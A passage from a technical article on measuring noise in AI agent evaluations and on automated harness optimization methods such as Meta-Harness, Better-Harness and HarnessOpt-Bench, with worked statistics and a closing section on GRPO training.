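Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than runs of different tasks. Treating five runs of 89 tasks as 445 independent tasks would therefore understate the standard error, at 2.3 points. Similar tasks, such as several questions about one document, also tend to succeed or fail together. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the calculated standard error on one reading test three times too small. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, corrects for them automatically.

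Paired comparison helps more. Both versions of the agent attempt the same tasks, and the developer looks at the difference on each one. A hard task lowers both scores, so most of the luck in task sampling cancels out. If the new version solves $u$ tasks that the old one failed, and fails $d$ tasks that the old one solved, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{u + d - \frac{(u-d)^2}{N}}$$

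Tasks with the same result in both versions don't appear in $u$ or $d$. This table continues the example of 89 tasks, a 60% success rate, and a quarter of the tasks changing between identical runs:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent scores, one run each | 7.3 points | 14.4 points |
| Independent scores, five runs each | 5.6 points | 11.0 points |
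| Paired, one run each | 5.3 points | 10.4 points |
| Paired, five runs each | 2.4 points | 4.6 points |

The paired rows are a best case, because they assume that each task is equally hard for both versions. A real change often makes some tasks easier and others harder, which adds back some task-sampling noise. Still, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found a similar pattern in real data. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two independent scores near 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable from noise. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. Across many evals, the paper found that run-to-run noise is usually larger than task-sampling noise once scores are paired, so extra runs are often worth their cost.

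These thresholds are still optimistic for planning, because a true improvement exactly as large as the threshold would produce a measured improvement above it only half the time. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs a developer needs to detect an improvement 80% of the time. With 500 tasks and typical noise, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. If the tasks are equally variable, a suite of 89 would need about 50 runs of each version to detect 2 points. These calculations account only for run-to-run noise, so the result would show only whether the new version is better on those 89 tasks.

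Published error bars often have the same limitation. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard calls for five runs per task and shows error bars of about 2 points. Wang objects that the intervals in the original Terminal-Bench paper leave out task sampling. Such intervals describe how much a score would move if someone reran the same tasks, but they are too narrow for a claim about command-line work in general.

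All of this applies to a single comparison planned in advance. A search that tries dozens of harnesses and keeps the best is also subject to selection bias.

### Cline's reruns

Cline's *Open-sourcing evals for open-weight agents* gives a practical example. There is little reason to think Cline exaggerated the noise in its scores. It sells the coding agent it tested, so it has an interest in good scores, and reporting noise makes them look less precise.

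Cline ran the same version of its agent several times on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench. With MiniMax M3, five runs scored between 43.8% and 56.2%. Between two consecutive runs, 11 tasks went from fail to pass and 18 from pass to fail, a net drop of 7.9 points. The paired formula gives a standard error of 6.0 points for that difference, so the drop is consistent with chance. With two other models, about a quarter of the tasks changed result between runs.

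Some of the variation has causes that Cline could remove. Three runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 38.2%, 44.9% and 48.3%, with 20, 17 and 9 errors respectively, which suggests that technical failures caused part of the difference. Cline recommends ruling these out before treating the remaining variation as a property of the agent.

Cline also reports a change that shortened very long tool outputs by deleting the middle. It says that the change helped two models and hurt two others. Its own reruns make this doubtful:

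| Model | Range over identical runs | Change with the shortening alone | Change with the final version of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | – | +9.0 | +13.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.3 (three runs) | +4.5 | +9.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.0 (two runs) | 0.0 | −4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.1 (three runs) | −4.5 | −6.7 |

Both DeepSeek drops are smaller than the differences between identical runs of the same model. Cline attributes the changes in the last column to the shortening, but they also include the effects of anything else that went into the final version. If the figures come from single runs, as they appear to, the threshold is about 10 points, and only the 13.5-point gain exceeds it. The results are therefore weak evidence that the same edit helps one model and hurts another, although that may well be true.

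The company that hosts a model may also affect the score. GLM-5.2 solved 66 tasks when Cline used the host CoreWeave and 55 when it used OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various hosts. Cline attributes the 11-task difference to the choice of host. But the difference is 12.4 percentage points, slightly less than the 13.6 needed to distinguish two independent scores at this level. A paired analysis might settle the question. Until then, a developer should use the same host for both versions of an agent.

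### Headroom and retiring tasks

Besides reducing noise, eval designers can make real differences easier to detect by choosing tasks on which those differences are larger. Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (83.8% to 78.9%) and by 12.7 points on the harder version 3.0 (33.8% to 21.1%). Using the formula for independent single runs, the gap grew from 0.8 to 1.7 standard errors, even though version 3.0 has fewer tasks.

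In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) turned this comparison into a general measure. They define a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, and its noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over the last stages of its training, with both divided by the average score. They then tested how well each benchmark's scores for small models trained on different datasets predicted which dataset would be best for a larger model. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor of a benchmark's accuracy on this test, but their ratio was (a correlation of 0.79). Some subsets with less than half of a benchmark's questions worked better than the full set.

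The study covers early model training, so it doesn't show that the ratio predicts good choices between harnesses. But a developer can calculate an equivalent ratio by dividing the spread of scores across several harnesses by the standard deviation across reruns of one of them. If the result is close to 1, the eval can't rank the harnesses.

An eval can be too hard to be informative about a particular agent. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GLM 5.2 solved only 5.1% of tasks, so someone tuning a harness for that model would learn little from most of them. Partial credit can help, because it distinguishes an agent that nearly finished from one that failed at the first step. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers long games promising for harness optimization, partly because they leave a lot of headroom and give the agent detailed feedback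 along the way.

Headroom also runs out as models improve. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) shows the three best models between 85.8% and 87.6% in October 2026, and the company no longer tests new models on it. Terminal-Bench 4.0 retires a task as saturated when every current model in every family solves it five times out of five. In that release, the maintainers removed two tasks for saturation, two because their solutions had become public, two because models refused them, and two for unresolved quality or compatibility problems. A team tuning its own agent can apply the same rule across versions of that agent and move saturated tasks to its regression suite.

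Changing an eval makes old scores harder to compare with new ones, so Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show what has to be redone. If the tasks or resources change, developers have to run their agents again. If only the grader changes, they can regrade the saved results, and if only the documentation changes, the old scores remain valid.

### Choosing tasks that separate the candidates

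If every candidate harness solves a task, the task adds the same amount to every score. If every candidate fails it, it adds nothing to any of them. In neither case does it affect the ranking, but the developer still pays for every run. (RL has a similar requirement for mixed results.)

Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026), in *Task-CoEvolve*, tried to spend less on such tasks. They started from Meta-Harness, which tests every new version of the harness on all the tasks. Their method tests each version on only some of them:

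1. **Collect a history.** Two starting harnesses attempt every task.
2. **Choose tasks.** For each new harness, the method draws a random subset, such as 20% of the tasks, and favors tasks with mixed results so far.
3. **Estimate the full score.** The method uses the results on the subset to estimate how the harness would have done on all the tasks.
4. **Pick a winner.** At the end, it selects the harness with the highest estimate.

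The chance of choosing task $t$ depends on the weight

$$w_t = \max\big(\bar p_t(1-\bar p_t),\ \ell_t\big) + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{n_t}}$$

where $\bar p_t$ is the share of past attempts that succeeded and $n_t$ is the number of attempts. The product $\bar p_t(1-\bar p_t)$ is 0.25 for a task solved half the time, 0.09 for one solved nine times out of ten, and 0 for one always solved or always failed. The small constant $\ell_t$ applies only to tasks that no harness has solved, since a better one might. The last term, with its constant $\lambda$, gives tasks with few attempts another chance.

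A plain average over the chosen tasks would be misleading, because one harness might get an easier subset than another. On Terminal-Bench, Miyai and colleagues therefore start from the average past success rate and correct it:

$$\hat S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all } t} \bar p_t + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{chosen } t} \frac{x_t - \bar p_t}{\pi_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the new harness's result on task $t$, and $\pi_t$ is the probability of choosing that task. The correction is 0 if the harness solves a task that earlier ones always solved, and it raises the harness's estimate if they usually failed the task. Dividing by $\pi_t$ gives more weight to tasks that the method rarely chooses, since each represents many that it skipped. A simpler weighted average performed badly, once giving an estimate of 85.9% to a harness that had solved one of its three tasks.

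Miyai and colleagues compared the method with testing on all tasks, with a fixed random subset, and with a new random subset for each harness. These are the percentages for the selected harnesses:

| Tasks used for each candidate | Text classification | Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Luna | Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (better starting harness) | 41.6 | 52.8 | 34.8 |
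| All | 48.6 | 62.9 | 42.7 |
| Fixed random 20% | 47.2 | 55.1 | 39.3 |
| New random 20% each time | 48.2 | 59.6 | 37.1 |
| Task-CoEvolve, 20% | 49.3 | 61.8 | 41.6 |

The text-classification scores are averages over three searches, measured on held-out examples. Task-CoEvolve scored 0.7 points higher than full testing, but this is smaller than the variation between searches (a standard deviation of 0.8 for both), so the two are about equal. On Terminal-Bench, the search and the final score used the same 89 tasks, with one attempt each. Task-CoEvolve solved one task fewer than full testing with each model. It solved two and four more than new random subsets, which is well within the noise. The results suggest that a search can work with a fifth of the test runs, but they don't establish that Task-CoEvolve's way of choosing tasks is better than choosing them at random.

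The savings are also smaller than 80% by some measures. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the cost of the search fell from $117 to $30, and the time from 22.2 hours to 11.5. Searching with new random subsets cost only $8, because tasks with mixed results tend to take longer than random ones. For $30, a developer could therefore test each harness on a much larger random subset, which Miyai and colleagues didn't try.

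The weights also don't show whether a task separates good harnesses from bad ones or is one that any harness solves half the time. In *AgentLens* (2026), one unchanged agent ran five times on each of 32 coding scenarios. It always passed 15, always failed one, and had mixed results on the other 16. In Miyai and colleagues' test with GPT-5.6 Luna, the two starting harnesses got different results on 23 of the 89 tasks, 13 in favor of one and 10 in favor of the other. About as many results changed between Cline's identical runs with other models. Running each starting harness several times would show which of those 23 tasks depend on the harness.

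## How a harness is improved against an eval

Once a developer has a reliable eval, they can start changing the harness. The methods are all forms of hill climbing, but they differ in who writes the changes (a person, another AI or the agent's own model), how much of the earlier results the writer can see, and how strict the rule is for keeping a change.

### LangChain's Better-Harness loop

Trivedy describes the procedure at LangChain, where an AI does most of the work:

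1. Collect eval cases and tag each one with the behavior it tests, such as choosing the right tool. Some cases come from employees, some from failures in recorded traces, and some from public datasets that LangChain adapts by hand.
2. Split each category into a search set and a held-out set, so that both cover the same behaviors.
3. Run the unchanged harness on both sets to get a baseline.
4. Read the traces to work out what went wrong.
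5. Make one change aimed at that failure. It can involve both a prompt and a tool if the two have to work together.
6. Run the cases again. Check that the change fixed the failure and that cases which used to pass still do. Then go back to step 4.
7. Have a person review the changes.

Each round is limited to one change because the effects of several changes can offset each other. If two changes go in together and the agent passes three more cases, one change may have gained five and the other lost two.

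LangChain tried the loop with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5. The loop found several instructions besides the one not to ask for information the user had already given. One was "Use reasonable defaults when the request clearly implies them." Before this, the agent had delayed simple jobs, such as emailing a report, because trivial details were missing. Another was "Ask domain-defining questions before implementation questions." For example, if someone asks for help with customer support, the agent should find out what the customers need before asking which software to connect.

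Trivedy published these scores, as cases passed before and after:

| Model | Search set, tool use | Search set, follow-up questions | Held-out, tool use | Held-out, follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1/2 → 2/2 | 0/3 → 2/3 | 7/8 → 7/8 | 2/6 → 6/6 |
| GLM-5 | 0/2 → 2/2 | 0/3 → 3/3 | 6/8 → 7/8 | 1/6 → 6/6 |

Held-out scores exist, but a later version of Trivedy's post on LangChain's site leaves out the table and describes the effects only in words.

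The held-out set has just 14 cases, but the improvement in follow-up questions is probably real. Sonnet 4.6 gained four cases and lost none. If the new harness were no better than the old one, each changed result would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and four gains out of four would happen one time in 16. GLM-5 gained five out of five, which would happen one time in 32. Both models attempted the same cases, so the two results aren't fully independent. Both models were already good at tool use on the held-out cases, and it hardly changed.

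LangChain already knew that its agent asked too many questions, and it picked a category of cases about that problem. The test therefore shows only that a fix for the problem works on new examples of it. There is also a small doubt about how separate the held-out cases were. The post names four follow-up cases in connection with the new instructions, but the search set had only three, so at least one of the four was probably a held-out case. That would be harmless if LangChain looked at it only after the instructions were final.

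### Deciding which changes to keep

A change often raises the total score while breaking cases that used to pass. Better-Harness can keep such a change. It then shows the AI which cases broke, so that the AI can repair them in the next round without losing the gain.

*Self-Harness*, in which an agent's own model proposes the edits, is stricter. It first groups failed runs by what the grader rejected and what the agent did to cause it. Two runs that timed out go into different groups if one kept repeating a command and the other was waiting for a download. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one group. *Self-Harness* tests each edit on two sets of tasks, and the model sees traces from only one. The edit stays if the number of passes rises on at least one set and falls on neither.

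This rule catches many harmful edits but lets through many useless ones. An edit that does nothing has about an even chance of avoiding a measured drop on each set, so it passes both at least a quarter of the time. Running the tasks more often makes harmful edits easier to catch but doesn't help catch useless ones. Useless edits lengthen the prompt and inflate the final score, because the rule keeps them only when random variation in the scores favors them.

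The second set, which *Self-Harness* calls held-out, is really a validation set because its results are used to decide which edits to keep. The reported gains on it are therefore probably somewhat too high. For MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench, the pass rate rose from 43.0% to 50.0% on the tasks whose traces the model saw, and from 40.5% to 61.9% on the others. Edits usually help most on the tasks that prompted them, so luck probably contributed to the larger gain on the other tasks.

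### LangChain's Terminal-Bench work

Two months before the Better-Harness post, Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, described a larger project. LangChain raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5%, about 12 more of the 89 tasks, with the model fixed at GPT-5.2-Codex. In each round, several AI agents read traces in parallel, and a main agent combined their findings into suggestions. Help from a person was useful at this stage but optional. These were the main changes:

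- The most common failure was that the agent wrote a solution, reread its own code, decided it looked fine and stopped. The new prompt tells it to write and run tests. When the agent tries to finish, the harness also steps in with a reminder to check the work against the task.
- At the start of a task, the harness lists the nearby folders and the installed tools, so the agent doesn't have to find them.
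- The harness counts edits to each file and suggests rethinking the approach after many edits to the same one. In some traces, the agent had tried more than ten small variations of something that didn't work.
- The harness warns the agent when time is running out.
- The model reasons longest while planning and checking, and less in between.

The last change shows how a harness setting can interact with a benchmark's rules. The agent scored only 53.9% with the longest reasoning throughout, because it kept running out of time, and 63.6% with the second-longest. The mixture scored 66.5%, but its 2.9-point lead amounts to fewer than three tasks and could easily be luck.

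Trivedy mentions no held-out tasks for this project. Both scores cover the whole benchmark, so 66.5% is a search-set score. Some of the changes may also help less outside the benchmark. Trivedy notes that real coding work usually has no strict time limit, and the new prompt tells the agent that automated tests will check its code.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6% in an earlier version of this harness. Trivedy says the score was lower because LangChain hadn't run the loop for Claude. That may be right, but without a score for Opus 4.6 in the original harness, nobody can tell how much of the improvement carried over to Claude. LangChain has since added harness profiles, which let developers set the prompt, tools and other parts separately for each model.

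### How Meta-Harness searches

Better-Harness improves one harness step by step. Meta-Harness, by Lee and colleagues, keeps every harness it has tried, including the failures, and lets the proposer learn from all of them. The goal is the harness with the highest average score for a fixed model $M$:

$$H^* = \arg\max_{H} J(M,H)$$

The algorithm can only estimate $J$, by running each harness on the search set. It works like this:

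1. Run a few existing harnesses on the search set. Save each one's code, scores and traces in its own folder.
2. Let the proposer look through all the folders. It decides for itself what to read, what went wrong, and whether to edit an old harness or write a new one. In the experiments, the proposer is Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6.
3. Reject any new harness that fails a quick test of whether it runs.
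4. Run the others on the search set, save the results, and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, return the harnesses that offer the best trade-offs between accuracy and cost.

A typical search tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. Testing one harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, so the proposer can't read everything and instead searches the folders with commands such as `grep`. During a search on Terminal-Bench, it read a median of 82 files per round, about 40% of them traces and 40% code. Earlier methods, such as the prompt optimizer GEPA, give the model between 100 and 30,000 tokens of feedback per step.

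The cost in step 5 is the amount of text that the harness adds to the model's prompt. A harness stays on the final list, called the Pareto frontier, unless another one is at least as accurate and adds no more text, and is better on one of those two measures. In the text-classification experiment, the frontier had eight harnesses. The one that added the least text added about 5,400 characters per question and was right 40.1% of the time. It prompts the model for a first guess, then shows it five similar examples that have the guessed label and five that don't, and lets it revise the guess. The most accurate harness added about 45,500 characters and was right 48.6% of the time. It lists every possible label, gives one relevant example of each, and adds pairs of similar examples with different labels. A developer can choose between them depending on how much an extra correct answer is worth.

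Lee and colleagues also published the proposer's notes from a search on Terminal-Bench. The starting harness, Terminus-KIRA, scored 64.4%. The first two candidates each combined a bug fix with a new prompt, and scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer's notes attributed the lower scores to the prompt, which told the agent to clean up and so made it delete files it still needed. The third candidate kept the bug fixes but dropped the new prompt, and scored 63.3%. After three more failures, the proposer stopped changing how the agent worked and only added information. The resulting harness, which lists the working folder, the installed programming languages and the available memory before the agent starts, was the best candidate up to that point.

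Lee and colleagues present this as causal reasoning about earlier failures. The reasoning is sensible, but the evidence is thin. All four scores are multiples of 1/90, which suggests about 90 runs per candidate, and with that few runs two identical harnesses can easily differ by 6 points. The proposer may therefore have been explaining random variation. The final idea has some support, since LangChain had also found it useful to tell the agent about its surroundings at the start, though on the same benchmark.

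Lee and colleagues found that improving the proposer's written instructions helped more than running additional rounds. They suggest a search set of 50 to 100 examples, either a varied selection of hard ones or ones that the starting harness gets wrong. A developer who picks the failures should run the starting harness on them again before comparing, because some of those failures were bad luck and it would do better the second time even without any changes.

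### What Meta-Harness found

These are the percentages for the harnesses that the searches produced, next to the best existing alternative that Lee and colleagues list:

| Test | Best existing alternative | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Three text-classification datasets | 40.9 | 48.6 |
| Nine classification datasets not used in the search | 70.2 | 73.1 |
| 200 olympiad-level math problems, average of five models | 38.1 | 38.8 |
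| Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8 | 76.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5 | 37.6 |

The first row has the strongest result. The new harness beat ACE, a hand-designed system that builds up notes from past examples, by 7.7 points on test examples, and it added less than a quarter as much text to the prompt. Most of the gain comes from one dataset, where the model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions and accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On a chemistry dataset, the new harness did slightly worse than ACE (14% against 16%).

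In the math experiment, the harness could look up worked solutions in a collection of more than 500,000 problems. The search for a better harness used 250 problems and produced 109 candidates. The winning harness sorts each problem into one of four types and looks up examples differently for each. For geometry, it takes close matches, while for combinatorics, it removes near-duplicates and also considers difficulty. Lee and colleagues then tested it on 200 new problems. Compared with no lookup, it raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, with gains from 1.6 to 8.7 points.

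The paper describes all five models as held-out, but one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, was used to choose the harness. This doesn't inflate the result, since excluding that model raises the average gain from 4.7 points to about 5.1. More importantly, most of the gain came from looking up examples at all. A standard method that retrieves five similar problems gained 4.0 points, so the search for a better harness added only 0.7. However, the standard method made two of the five models slightly worse, while the new harness improved all of them.

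The Terminal-Bench results are weaker evidence, because the search and the final score used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues say the benchmark is too small to split and other teams tune on it in the same way. They checked the code for answers to specific tasks, but that can't detect a harness that scored well by chance. With Opus 4.6, the new harness beat Terminus-KIRA by 1.7 points, or about one and a half tasks. The 81.8% in the table is ForgeCode's score, which Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce from the public code.

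### Scores, summaries or full traces

What does the proposer need to see? Lee and colleagues ran the text-classification search in three ways. The proposer always had the earlier code and scores. In the second version it also had summaries written by a language model, and in the third it had the full traces. The table gives the accuracy of the candidates on the search set, and the number of candidates that beat a plain prompt with no examples:

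| What the proposer saw | Median candidate | Best candidate | Better than a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 | 26 |
| Code, scores and summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 | 23 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 | 39 |

With traces, a typical candidate scored higher than the best candidate from either of the other searches. These scores are from the search set, so they overestimate real accuracy. The harness that Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6% on the test examples. The comparison is still informative because all three rows are search-set scores.

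Each candidate builds on earlier ones, so one good idea in the second round can raise all the scores that follow. A whole search is therefore closer to one independent observation than to 40. The gap is still probably too big to be luck. When Miyai and colleagues repeated Meta-Harness searches on text classification, the final test accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

The summaries didn't help at all. Lee and colleagues suggest that they leave out the details needed to diagnose a failure. They may be right about these summaries, but other kinds could still be useful. *Self-Harness* gives its proposer grouped descriptions of failures instead of raw traces, and its harnesses still improved.

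### HarnessOpt-Bench

It is hard to compare these methods from their own papers, because each one uses different tasks, starting harnesses and budgets. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, hold these fixed and change only the proposer. The proposer gets a simple starting harness, called the seed, and has to improve it. What it can see depends on the set of tasks:

- For the search tasks, it sees the task, the result of each run and the traces.
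- For the validation tasks, it sees only the overall score. If it knew which tasks had failed, it could write fixes for those tasks in particular.
- It sees nothing from the held-out tasks. After the proposer submits a final harness, a separate server runs that harness three times on each held-out task.

The proposer can run the equivalent of four full passes through the search tasks and four through the validation tasks. It can't change the agent's model, the environment or the grader. The software enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the proposer following instructions.

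There are four groups of tasks. OfficeQA asks questions about a collection of documents, BrowseComp-Plus requires research in a fixed set of web pages, Terminal-Bench supplies command-line work, and GAIA tests general assistants. The seeds start at different levels, so Ursekar and colleagues measure how much of the headroom each proposer gains:

$$g = \frac{\text{new} - \text{seed}}{1 - \text{seed}}$$

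On OfficeQA, the seed scores 0.341, which leaves headroom of 0.659. A new harness that scores 0.671 has gained 0.330, or half of the headroom, so $g = 0.5$. If the new harness scores below the seed, $g$ is negative. The GAIA seed doesn't work and scores 0, so $g$ there equals the new harness's score.

Ursekar and colleagues scored 111 runs. The core of the experiment is five models, each of which worked on every group of tasks twice in OpenCode and twice in its own company's coding harness (Claude Code, Codex or Kimi CLI). This table gives the average $g$ in OpenCode, followed by the average in the company's harness:

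| Proposer | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.48 / 0.41 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.47 / 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.33 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.16 / 0.23 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.28 / 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.29 / 0.49 | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.31 / 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.14 / 0.07 | 0.02 / −0.03 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.30 |
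| Resolution band | ±0.045 | ±0.066 | ±0.054 | ±0.035 |

The resolution band is a rough measure of noise. Ursekar and colleagues calculated it as the median difference between two scorings of the same harness, and they treat any smaller difference in the table as unresolved. This threshold is low, because about half of repeat scorings of an identical harness would differ by more. The band also leaves out the variation between searches, which can be much larger. For example, Kimi K3 in OpenCode reached 0.23 in one OfficeQA run and 0.59 in the other.

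Opus 5 is ahead on most tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra is last on nearly all of them, and the order of the three in between is uncertain. Switching the proposer's model changed $g$ by 0.142 on average, while switching its coding harness changed it by 0.079. Neither kind of coding harness was better overall, but on GAIA both GPT models did much better in Codex. Newer models tend to be better proposers. Over five GPT releases, $g$ on OfficeQA rose from 0.03 to 0.49.

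These gains look less impressive next to harnesses that already exist. Ursekar and colleagues ran several popular coding harnesses on the same held-out tasks, with the same agent model and no tuning. The scores in the third column follow from the highest $g$ for each group of tasks:

| Tasks | Seed | Best tuned harness | Best existing harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 34.1 | about 76 | 73.4 |
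| BrowseComp-Plus | 46.2 | about 72 | 70.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | 24.1 | about 46 | 60.7 |
| GAIA | 0 | 49 | 50.8 |

On three of the four, the best proposer's harness only matched an existing one, and on Terminal-Bench it scored far below an existing harness. A developer should therefore try a few existing harnesses before paying for a search. The seeds were made weak to leave room for improvement, so the benchmark doesn't test how much a proposer could improve a strong harness. The small gain of Meta-Harness over Terminus-KIRA suggests that the improvement may be much smaller.

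The final score was also usually lower than the best validation score from the proposer's search. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores tends to produce such a gap, although the validation tasks may also have been easier.

### Which parts of the harness proposers change

Before looking at the other tasks, Ursekar and colleagues listed eight things that a proposer could change on OfficeQA, such as the prompt, the step limit, the tools and the error handling. Proposers that tried changing more of them tended to gain more. The rank correlation was between 0.34 and 0.88 depending on the tasks, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and −1 means they are reversed. Proposers that tried more things also did more work overall, so the variety of changes may not have caused the larger gains.

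An earlier paper, *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), found that proposers mostly edited prompts, but its experiments used older models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the core runs of HarnessOpt-Bench, 77 of 80 proposers edited the prompt, and 73 also edited the code that controls the agent's loop. Newer models seem more likely to change the program itself, although the seeds in HarnessOpt-Bench may also have had more obvious faults in that code.

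### Do traces help?

HarnessOpt-Bench seems to contradict the Meta-Harness experiment on traces. Proposers that spent more of their actions reading evaluation output tended to gain less, with rank correlations between −0.31 and −0.64. Proposers requested detailed traces in only seven of the 111 runs, 16 times in total. In the other runs, they relied on the short results for each task.

The two findings are more compatible than they look. Lee and colleagues tested directly whether traces help by removing them, while Ursekar and colleagues only observed how much each proposer chose to read. A proposer may read more because it can't find the problem, in which case the extra reading doesn't cause the poor result. The correlations are also weak evidence. On three of the four groups of tasks, they compare only ten combinations of model and coding harness, and a correlation across ten combinations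 has to reach about 0.65 to stand out from chance. So few runs opened a detailed trace that the benchmark hardly tests how useful detailed traces are. Ursekar and colleagues themselves say that their result doesn't make diagnosis unnecessary.

The proposers without traces may also have had different information in the two studies. HarnessOpt-Bench let every proposer see which search tasks had failed. In the Meta-Harness experiment, a proposer that received only scores may not have had access to which examples the model misclassified or which labels it output instead. That information is most of what a trace contains in text classification. If the proposer lacked it, the 15-point gap in median accuracy shows the value of knowing what failed, and the value of reading every step of a long run is still unknown.

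Pan and colleagues' experiment on improving a harness without grades suggests something similar. On SWE-Bench Pro, their model gained almost nothing by working directly from old traces, and most of the improvement came from diagnosing failures in new runs.

In *AT-AT*, a Netflix study, Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) put the first 4,000 characters of every failed run into the proposer's instructions, along with a few successful runs. The proposer therefore sees part of every failure even if it doesn't open the files that hold the full traces. It edits only the agent's tools, in one pass, without testing any candidates. In a simulated support desk for a phone company, for example, one tool reported a customer's data use and data limit. The edited version also reports how much data is left, so the agent doesn't have to calculate it.

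They tested the result on held-out tasks from a corrected version of τ²-bench, with 30 attempts per task. Success rose by a statistically significant 7.25 points on the phone-company tasks. It also rose by about 7 points on the airline tasks, but that gain was not significant, and it fell slightly on the retail tasks. So a single reading of old traces can improve an agent on new tasks, at least in one of three areas.

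In another version, the proposer could edit only the tools' descriptions, not their code. This version did substantially worse on the airline and phone-company tasks. But Ravichandran and colleagues had also taken the traces out of the proposer's instructions and left them only in the files, so either change could explain the drop. To find out which, they would have to put the traces back in the instructions while still letting the proposer edit only the descriptions.

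## Using the same eval to train the model's weights

Harness optimization leaves the model's weights unchanged, but developers can use the same tasks, environment and grader to train them, because reinforcement learning needs exactly these parts.

### An eval as a training environment

In RL, a model gets a prompt, acts in an environment and receives a reward. In the broken lamp example, the prompt is the customer's complaint, the environment is the copy of the shop's database, and the reward is the grader's score, such as 1 for a correct refund and 0 for anything else.

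Some software works for both evals and training. According to *Turn Eval Results Into a Better Model*, a developer can define the task and the reward in Python with Prime Intellect's verifiers library, then use the company's hosted service to train a model on them from a short configuration file. Harbor, a framework from the creators of Terminal-Bench, manages isolated test machines, runs the agent loop and monitors rollouts. Cline uses it to run many eval tasks in parallel, and training requires the same services.

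Training also requires access to the model's weights, whereas an eval works on any commercial model that accepts requests. Training takes many more rollouts than an eval, too. Running the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench five times takes 445 rollouts, while each RL run in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used 24,000.

### How GRPO learns from scores

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common RL algorithm for language models. Like the simpler formula $A = R - b$, it compares each attempt's score with the average over a group of attempts at the same task, say eight. It then also divides by how much the scores in the group vary. The advantage of attempt $i$, with score $r_i$, is

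$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average score, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The algorithm limits how far it adjusts the weights at each step, because a big change based on a few attempts could damage the model.

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. A success has a larger advantage when fewer attempts succeed. If only one does, its advantage is +2.65. If none or all of them succeed, all eight advantages are zero, as with the simpler formula.

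Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the support agent verifies the customer's identity and refunds the $60 but never closes the ticket, the grader returns 0, and training makes the identity check slightly less likely along with the mistake. This usually does little harm because successful attempts include the identity check too. Over many attempts, the effects on the check roughly cancel out, and training mainly discourages leaving the ticket open.

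How often does a task produce any signal? If the model solves it with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

| Success rate on the task | Chance that eight attempts give a signal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

If the model solves a task 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts provide no training signal, but the developer still pays for them. Groups of 64 would raise the chance of a signal from 8% to 47%, at eight times the cost per group.

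Cline points out that GRPO depends on run-to-run variation, but technical failures can make that variation misleading. If a test machine crashes in two of the eight attempts, the group has mixed results, and training discourages whatever the model did before the crashes. Random crashes only slow learning. But if crashes happen mostly when the agent uses a lot of memory, the model may learn to avoid approaches that would work on a machine with more memory.

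### Keeping test tasks out of training

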